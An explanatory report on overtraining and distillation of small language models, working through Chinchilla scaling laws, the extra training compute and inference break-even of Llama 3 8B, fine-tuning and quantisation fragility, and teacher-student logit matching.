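# Distillation and overtraining in small language models, and whether their gains count as algorithmic progress

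## What are compute-optimal training, overtraining, distillation and algorithmic progress?

Distillation and overtraining are two ways to improve a small language model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Larger models are usually better, but they cost more each time someone uses them. In distillation, the developer trains a small model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. In overtraining, the developer keeps the model small and trains it on far more text than would make the best use of the training budget. Overtraining differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new text. Both methods have helped small models improve quickly. They also complicate estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of ability is falling, which researchers use to judge the pace of AI.

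### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to improve its predictions. Tokens are the units of text the model reads, either whole words or fragments of words. In Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of open models, a token of English averages 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, in a training run.

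A good estimate of training compute needs only the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$. Take a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs about $2N$ FLOP. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the computer has to find gradients for the weights and also for the inputs to each layer. Each of those two jobs costs about $2N$, so the backward pass comes to $4N$ and the total to $6N$ per token. Over the whole run,

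$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this count, and it has been the standard one since.

It mainly leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. The formula in *CWM* implies that attention adds about 13 percent for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, at its training length of 8,192 tokens. For small models, it also matters whether $N$ includes the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers; *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring them biases the estimates. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, $N$ should count only the active parameters. Errors of ten percent are tolerable here because the runs worth comparing often differ by a factor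 of ten or a hundred.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text held out from training. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these values are averaged over the text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5 percent.

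### The loss law and the Chinchilla rule

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of training compute. A larger model leaves less of it for reading text, and a smaller model leaves more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

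$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of size $N$ falls short of the ideal predictor. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Both exponents are near one third, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens shrinks the corresponding term by about a fifth and leaves the other term unchanged.

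The compute-optimal split is the pair $N$, $D$ with the lowest loss for a given $C$. Since $C \approx 6ND$, the budget fixes the product of the two, and one can replace $D$ by $C/(6N)$ and set the derivative of the loss with respect to $N$ to zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the algebra line by line. The condition that comes out is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},$$

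which means that one percent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

The optimal number of tokens per parameter, $D_{\text{opt}}/N_{\text{opt}}$, therefore scales as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly depends on the compute budget $C$.

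The coefficients that Hoffmann's team published were wrong because their fitting program stopped too early. They imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the team's other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula, obtaining $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. With these values and a budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the equations above give an optimal model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. At $10^{21}$ FLOP the optimal ratio is about 22, so the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

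It takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their result. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model that had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

The compute-optimal ratio can differ from 20 tokens per parameter. From experiments on the Llama 3 data, Meta's researchers estimated that the optimum for a budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. They also found that at large budgets, modest departures from the optimum change the loss little. The loss law itself deserves more caution, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026)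 reports that it fits the original data well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger budgets.

### Overtraining

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the compute optimum minimises only the loss for a fixed training budget. It does not account for the cost of running the finished model. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore prefer a smaller model with more training, even though a larger one could reach the same quality with less training compute.

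Llama 3 8B is a clear example. Meta (2024), announcing the model, put the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size at roughly 200 billion tokens (20 per parameter would make it 160 billion) and trained it on up to 15 trillion. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, over ninety times the rule of thumb. The compute follows from the formula:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

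*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists the same figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the largest model in Meta's report, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure.

The table compares Llama 3 8B with some other models. The token count for Llama 2 7B comes from *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The count for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B comes from *UberWeb*.

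| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
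| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3 8B has almost nine times fewer parameters than Chinchilla, yet its training took about a fifth more compute. A small model takes less compute to run, but it may not have taken less to train. Developers other than Meta also train on many more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla did. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that, among models whose parameters anyone can download, tokens per active parameter had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

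### Teacher and student

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student may learn to match the teacher's logits, which are the scores the teacher gives to every possible next token, or it may train on synthetic data, which is text the teacher has written or rewritten. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites it as keeping 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of BERT's training compute. The 3 percent is student-only compute, meaning the compute of the student's own training run. A teacher-inclusive figure would add some share of the compute used to train BERT.

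### Algorithmic progress

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) defined algorithmic progress as the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a past capability. Researchers had long reported progress in machine learning as record scores, which reflect both better methods and bigger budgets, so Hernandez and Brown proposed holding performance fixed instead. Their benchmark was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test images. They took public code for later networks, trained each one from scratch until it did as well as AlexNet, and counted the operations. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the training images and each pass took half as much compute. The compute requirement had halved every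 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute used in the final training run, so their method would leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. They measured training compute rather than the compute needed to run a system, because they cared more about what it was possible to build. Their measure therefore doesn't count the savings from overtraining a small model so that it takes less compute to run. Their result also depends on how long the original model trained, because an overtrained starting point makes later progress look larger. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

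Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They count one method as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. They estimated from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). They also calculated that, at the scale of the largest models of the time, the Chinchilla rule alone cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four compared with the earlier advice from Kaplan's team. On this definition, a better choice of $N$ and $D$ counts as algorithmic progress, and deliberately moving away from the best choice looks like a step back.

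An improvement's compute multiplier is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same capability. If an old method needs $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the new method has a compute multiplier of 4. A developer who uses $10^{24}$ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, because the old method would need that much to do equally well. This assumes that the multiplier stays the same as compute increases, which is not always true.

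Much of the confusion about small models comes from conflating catch-up progress with frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. If the best model of one year took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train and a rival matches it a year later with $10^{24}$, catch-up progress was tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this rate. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. With frontier progress, a developer can use $10^{25}$ FLOP to train a more capable model this year than anyone could have trained with the same compute last year.

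Many improvements, such as a better optimiser, help both developers who are catching up and those at the frontier. Distillation helps those catching up more, as Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay. If the largest model anyone has trained took $10^{25}$ FLOP, distilling it lets others come close with less compute, but it does not give a developer with $10^{25}$ FLOP a way to reach a higher capability. Measurements of catch-up can begin only once somebody has reached the capability, so they miss any earlier savings. Hernandez and Brown thought that the larger savings probably come in that earlier period, in making a capability possible at all, so their factor of 44 might badly understate progress.

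The main example of overtraining in this report is Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's July 2024 update of Llama 3 8B. It is not a pure example, because Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. The main example of distillation is the small models in Google's Gemma family. The $6ND$ estimate includes all of Llama's extra training tokens, so the model seems to need a lot of compute for what it can do. For a small Gemma model, $N$ and $D$ cover only the student, so the estimate omits the teacher's compute and the model seems to need little. $6ND$ alone therefore can't show how much of the apparent gain in small models is compute saved and how much is compute used on another model.

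## What does training a small model far past the compute-optimal point buy, and what does it cost?

Training a model of fixed size on more text keeps lowering its loss, because every extra token shrinks the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ of the loss law. The refitted coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues predict a loss of 2.157 for a model with 8 billion parameters after 160 billion tokens, the Chinchilla amount, and 2.022 after the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 8B. The longer run takes 94 times as much compute. The same compute, $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, could instead train a model with 81 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.968. Overtraining therefore produces a better small model but uses training compute less efficiently, so any saving has to come later, when people run the model.

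### The extra training compute in Llama 3 8B

One way to measure the worse return is to find the compute-optimal model that would have the same loss as Llama 3 8B, and compare the two training runs. Let $R$ be the part of the loss above the floor $E$:

$$R = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At the compute optimum, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ equals $\beta B/D^{\beta}$. The size term then makes up a share $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of $R$, and the data term makes up the rest. Solving for the parameters and tokens of the matching model gives

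$$N' = \left(\frac{A}{R}\cdot\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad D' = \left(\frac{B}{R}\cdot\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The training penalty is $ND/(N'D')$, the overtrained model's compute divided by the matching model's.

The table shows this calculation for three sets of coefficients. Hoffmann and colleagues printed $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Besiroglu's team found more precise exponents in that paper's source file, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$. The last column uses their own refit, with exponents to four decimal places.

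| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term for Llama 3 8B | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.173 |
| Data term for Llama 3 8B | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Predicted loss | 1.949 | 1.944 | 2.022 |
| Parameters of the matching model | 26 billion | 29 billion | 34 billion |
| Tokens for the matching model | 2.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.64 trillion |
| Its tokens per parameter | 89 | 56 | 19 |
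| Its training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Training penalty for Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The three columns have similar size terms but different data terms. With the printed coefficients, the benefit of more text diminishes slowly, so even a compute-optimal model should be trained on 89 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 21 times that many. With the refit, the optimum is 19 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B used 98 times as many. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounts for the gap between the first two columns. The rest of the difference arose because the fitting program stopped too early.

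The refit deserves more weight because it fits the recovered data better than either version of the original coefficients and agrees with the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. Still, 5.5 is a rough figure, because the standard error on $B$ alone is more than half its value and the coefficients describe Hoffmann's training text, which differs from Meta's.

### Does the loss law hold for overtrained models?

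Hoffmann's longest runs used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the number used to train Llama 3 8B. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether the law holds at higher ratios of tokens to parameters. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web-text datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

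Their version of the law uses compute $C$ and the ratio $M = D/N$ in place of $N$ and $D$. If the two exponents are equal, as they nearly are, setting $\eta = \alpha/2$ turns the loss law into

$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}.$$

The ratio $M$ changes only the factor in brackets. On a chart with logarithmic axes, $L - E$ should therefore fall along parallel lines as compute grows, one line for each ratio. Gadre's team found such lines for ratios from 20 to 640. The penalty then depends only on how far a developer overshoots the best ratio, and the size of the model drops out. For a model at $m$ times the best ratio, the formula gives

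$$\text{penalty} = \left(\frac{m^{\eta} + m^{-\eta}}{2}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.178$, the average implied by the refit, training at twice the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters takes 4 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Training at ten times the optimal ratio takes 58 percent more compute, and training at a hundred times the ratio takes 5.5 times as much. The penalty also depends heavily on the assumed optimum. If the 41 tokens per parameter that Meta estimated as optimal for its largest model also held at the scale of Llama 3 8B, the smaller model would have taken about 3.4 times the compute needed for the same loss.

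In their main test, Gadre and colleagues fitted the law to five small models and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. Four of the small models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, with 11 million parameters, on 320. The larger run used 300 times the compute of all five together, and the prediction was within 0.7 percent of the actual loss. The error was also 0.7 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained near the compute optimum.

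An error of 0.7 percent is good accuracy for loss but less impressive for compute. Near a loss of 2.02, that error is 0.014, and according to the refit, lowering the loss by that much takes almost 50 percent more compute. So the experiment supports the shape of the law but doesn't determine the penalty for a particular model very precisely.

Loss must also track how well a model performs tasks. Gadre's team found that the average error on 17 benchmark tasks falls predictably with loss, and they predicted that average for the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 3.6 percent. Error on individual tasks was much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 26 to 82 percent, depending on the training text.

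Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, tested higher ratios by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others to at most 1,000. Neither loss nor the average score on a wide set of benchmarks levelled off. But when they fitted the loss law only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated how much the longest runs would gain from their extra text. The coefficients in the table above also come from runs with ordinary ratios. Llama 3 8B may therefore have gained less from its 15 trillion tokens than they predict, which would make the true penalty higher.

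Part of the problem may be that the equation adds up the effects of size and data as if they were independent. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a law that couples the two. On one large set of training runs, the coupled law had less than half the error when extrapolating to more tokens. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the equation, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions.

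### When does running the model repay the training?

A forward pass costs about $2N$ FLOP per token, whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. If users put $T$ tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total compute is

$$6ND + 2NT.$$

Sardana and colleagues minimise this sum while holding the loss fixed. They assume that models with the same loss attract the same demand, and that the developer can estimate demand before training.

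The best choice satisfies a simple condition. Making the model one percent smaller saves one percent of the whole sum, and reading one percent more text adds one percent of the training part only. At the optimum, the two changes have to buy loss at the same price, so

$$\frac{\alpha A/N^{\alpha}}{\beta B/D^{\beta}} = \frac{6ND + 2NT}{6ND} = 1 + \frac{T}{3D}.$$

If the model is never used, $T = 0$ and the Chinchilla condition applies. As $T$ grows, the data term has to shrink relative to the size term, so the best choice is a smaller model trained on more text. No simple formula gives $N$ and $D$ in terms of $T$, so Sardana's team solved for them numerically. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer cuts total compute by 17 percent.

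For Llama 3 8B, the break-even point is the demand at which its lifetime compute equals that of the matching model:

$$T = \frac{3\,(ND - N'D')}{N' - N}.$$

The break-even point is 9.9 trillion tokens with Hoffmann's printed coefficients and 11.4 trillion with the refit. These figures are close even though the training penalties differ by almost a factor of three. The refit increases the extra training, but it also makes the alternative model larger, with 34 billion parameters instead of 26 billion, so that model takes more compute to run. At 10 billion tokens a day, reaching break-even would take about three years. Meta released the parameters for anyone to download, so the relevant demand is the total across all users, who get most of the saving.

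At the break-even point of 11.4 trillion served tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 34-billion-parameter match each use a total of $9.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. By the refit, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with a total of $5.1 \times 10^{23}$. For a developer counting only FLOP, Meta's choice of 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens for Llama would minimize total compute only if expected demand reached about 69 trillion tokens with the printed coefficients, or 190 trillion with the refit.

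Break-even comes sooner when measured in money rather than FLOPs, because chips do less useful work per second when generating text. According to Sardana et al., training typically uses 40 to 60 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, while generation can use as little as 1 percent because the model produces its output one token at a time. They assume an average request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens. If training and input processing run at 50 percent and output at 1 percent, the average served token costs 38 times as much per FLOP as a training token. Llama 3 8B then breaks even at 260 to 300 billion served tokens, or about a billion requests. This assumes chip time costs the same for training and serving. Serving on cheaper chips, or handling many requests at once, would raise the break-even point.

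A model can use close to the minimum FLOP and still cost much more than the cheapest alternative. Sardana's team found that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens used only 1.3 percent more FLOP than the alternative that used the least, but cost 36 percent more than the cheapest one.

A small model may also be easier to fit on a phone or a single graphics card. $6ND + 2NT$ doesn't account for that benefit, which could be enough on its own for some developers to choose a small model.

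### Many answers to the same question

If a system generates ten answers to each question and keeps a good one, the output tokens in the formula above rise tenfold, and far fewer questions are needed to break even. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include this effect when choosing a model. They fix one compute budget for training, $6ND$, and another for use, $2Nk$, where $k$ is the number of answers the model samples, so halving the model's size doubles the number of answers it can give.

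Their measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer to a question is right with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 10 percent of the time on a single try will succeed 94 percent of the time if it gets 27 tries. Repeated tries favour small models as long as they are not too weak on a single try, and overtraining improves their single-try accuracy.

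The team fitted two versions of this law, one for loss and one for accuracy, to 106 training checkpoints (saved states of a model) with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both versions, the optimal model was much smaller than under the Chinchilla rule and trained on many more tokens per parameter. The team also trained 21 overtrained checkpoints to check the forecasts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model scored 49.9 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the best model chosen by the Chinchilla method. The overtrained model had 37 million parameters, about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 answers per question. The Chinchilla model had 455 million parameters, about 21 tokens per parameter and two answers per question.

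Small overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task), though fine-tuning lowered the recommended ratio somewhat. But every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and some scores were tiny. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the small overtrained models scored 0.14 percent before fine-tuning, against 0.07 percent. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. That suits problems with an automatic check, such as running a program against tests. For other problems, somebody has to pick out the right answer, and the advantage would shrink.

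On this account, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rises with the number of questions a developer expects the model to answer and the number of tokens it generates for each, so no single ratio can replace 20.

### Ratios in recent models, and the limits of more text

Six of the seven small models in the table below were trained on at least as many tokens per parameter as Llama 3 8B. The token counts come from *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), except for Qwen3-8B's, which comes from *UberWeb*. The two 2026 rows are experimental models, one from Roberts's team and the other from *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026).

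| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2025 | 1 billion | 4–6 trillion | 4,000–6,000 |
| Open-sci 1.3B | 2025 | 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 770 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| Apertus 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Yano's 1B model | 2026 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
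| Roberts's 37M model | 2026 | 37 million | 0.12 trillion | 3,100 |

At these ratios, each further token lowers the loss very little. According to the refit, doubling the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model from 160 to 320 billion tokens lowers its loss by 0.037, while doubling it from 15 to 30 trillion lowers it by only 0.007. With 36 trillion tokens, the number used to train Qwen3-8B, such a model would match a compute-optimal model of 38 billion parameters instead of 34 billion, and the training penalty would rise from 5.5 to about 10.

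The loss law also limits how much overtraining can help. Even with unlimited text, the size term of an 8-billion-parameter model stays at 0.173, so the model would only match a compute-optimal one with 55 billion parameters. In general, the refit implies that overtraining cannot make a model match a compute-optimal one more than about seven times its size. Harm de Vries had earlier proposed a limit nearer three times. Sardana's team saw no sign of the levelling off that this would imply, but note that it could begin beyond the ratios they tested.

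Developers may run out of text before the ceiling matters. Llama 3 8B was trained on 23 times as many tokens as its compute-optimal match would need, according to the refit. Gadre's team met the same limit on a smaller scale. One of their datasets held 138 billion tokens, so they could train their 1.4-billion-parameter model on only 80 tokens per parameter without repeating text. At Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would have needed about 760 trillion tokens. Heavy overtraining is therefore mainly an option for small models, and Sardana's calculation assumes that the developer has all the text required. Distillation may improve a small model more efficiently than adding more tokens.

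### Harder to fine-tune?

Most people use models that developers have fine-tuned after this first stage of training (known as pre-training), typically to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same fine-tuning to checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints trained on more text always did better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent on science questions. It did only as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

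Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They attribute it to parameters becoming more sensitive to change as training continues. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text. Past some point, the added damage outweighed the gain from further training, and fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. Gentler fine-tuning can delay the harm, but the model may learn less of the new task. The team also proved that in a simple two-layer linear network, the harm is unavoidable if the new task differs enough from the old one and nothing restrains the changes to the parameters.

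In OLMo-1B, the harm appeared beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The team did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B falls between the two at 1,875 tokens per parameter, so these results don't show whether the harm occurred there.

Two later papers attribute much of the problem to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training to reduce the final loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, find that lowering it also leaves the model in a "sharper" position, where small changes to the parameters have larger effects. SmolLM3's learning rate stayed constant for most of training and fell only near the end, and the model's tendency to lose old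 abilities during fine-tuning jumped just when the rate fell. The researchers say that their evidence is correlational.

Yano and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens under several learning-rate schedules, including one that kept the rate high and constant. Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate model had a loss 0.048 higher than the best alternative, but afterwards its average benchmark score was 0.7 points better. With an extra stage of training on 500 billion tokens, the advantage grew to 1.4 points.

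This suggests that the harm is partly avoidable, but the number of training tokens may still contribute to it. Yano's team compared learning-rate schedules on the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot show whether training on less text would have worked even better. In Springer's small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet the models trained for longer were still more fragile.

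### Harder to compress?

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and often speeds up the model. It serves the same purpose as overtraining, so it would be awkward if the two worked against each other. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that they do. From a suite of 465 training runs, they estimated the loss that quantisation adds when it takes place after training:

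$$\delta = C_T\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of bits, and $C_T$ and the three $\gamma$s are fitted constants. The damage grows exponentially as the number of bits falls, and it grows roughly as a power of tokens per parameter, since $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ are similar. Past a certain amount of text, further training increases the damage from quantisation by more than it lowers the unquantised model's loss, so the quantised model gets worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest models at low precision.

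The damage from quantisation also depends on the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured this damage at hundreds of points in the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. They also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on different numbers of tokens, up to 100 billion, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was about the same regardless of training length.

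They then repeated part of Kumar's experiment. With the original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, quantisation damage again grew with the amount of training text. With a constant rate and a short final drop, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed level in a 160-million-parameter one. This is stronger evidence than the replies on fine-tuning, because the experiment varies the amount of text and the schedule separately. It suggests that Kumar's formula mixes the effect of more text with that of the learning rate, and that it probably overstates the damage for models as overtrained as Llama 3 8B. Averaging the parameters of several final training runs, as OLMo 2's developers did for the larger models, also left less quantisation damage than any single run.

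## How does a larger teacher make a small model better?

In ordinary training, the only feedback a small model gets at each token of text is which token came next. A larger model, called the teacher, can give the small model, or student, more feedback because it assigns a probability to every token that might have come next. Distillation uses this to get more out of each token, whereas overtraining adds more tokens. A student can match the teacher's probabilities, train on text the teacher wrote, start as a cut-down copy of the teacher, or write its own answers for the teacher to score. Developers often combine these methods.

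### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The softmax function turns a model's logits, its scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities. A token $v$ with logit $z_v$ has the probability

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1.

Suppose the text so far is "She drank a cup of", and the only tokens in the vocabulary are "tea", "coffee" and "gravel". The teacher's logits are 4, 3 and 0. In the training text, the next token is "tea". The student has learned nothing yet, so it gives each token a probability of one third.

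| Next token | Student at the start | Target in ordinary training | Teacher's target, τ = 1 | Teacher's target, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 33% | 100% | 72% | 57% |
| coffee | 33% | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| gravel | 33% | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_S(x)$, where $x$ is the token that came next and $p_S$ is the student's probability. Distillation replaces that single token with the teacher's whole distribution $p_T$:

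$$L = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v).$$

With either loss, a training step pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. Ordinary training pushes "tea" up by 0.67 and both "coffee" and "gravel" down by 0.33, treating the two wrong answers the same. The teacher's distribution (at a temperature of 1) pushes "tea" up by 0.39, "coffee" down by only 0.07 and "gravel" down by 0.32, so the student learns from one sentence that "coffee" is a sensible continuation and "gravel" is not.

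If the teacher is accurate, ordinary training would eventually give the small model the same probabilities. About 27 percent of similar sentences would end in "coffee", and over many of them the pushes would average out to the push the teacher gives. Distillation supplies that average at once. It also passes on the teacher's errors, because the loss trains the small model to match every teacher probability, including the wrong ones.

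A higher temperature flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 1, "coffee" is 20 times as likely as "gravel", and "gravel" hardly affects the loss. At 2, the ratio falls to 4.5, so the student gets a stronger signal about how the unlikely tokens compare. The developer applies the same temperature to the student's logits during training.

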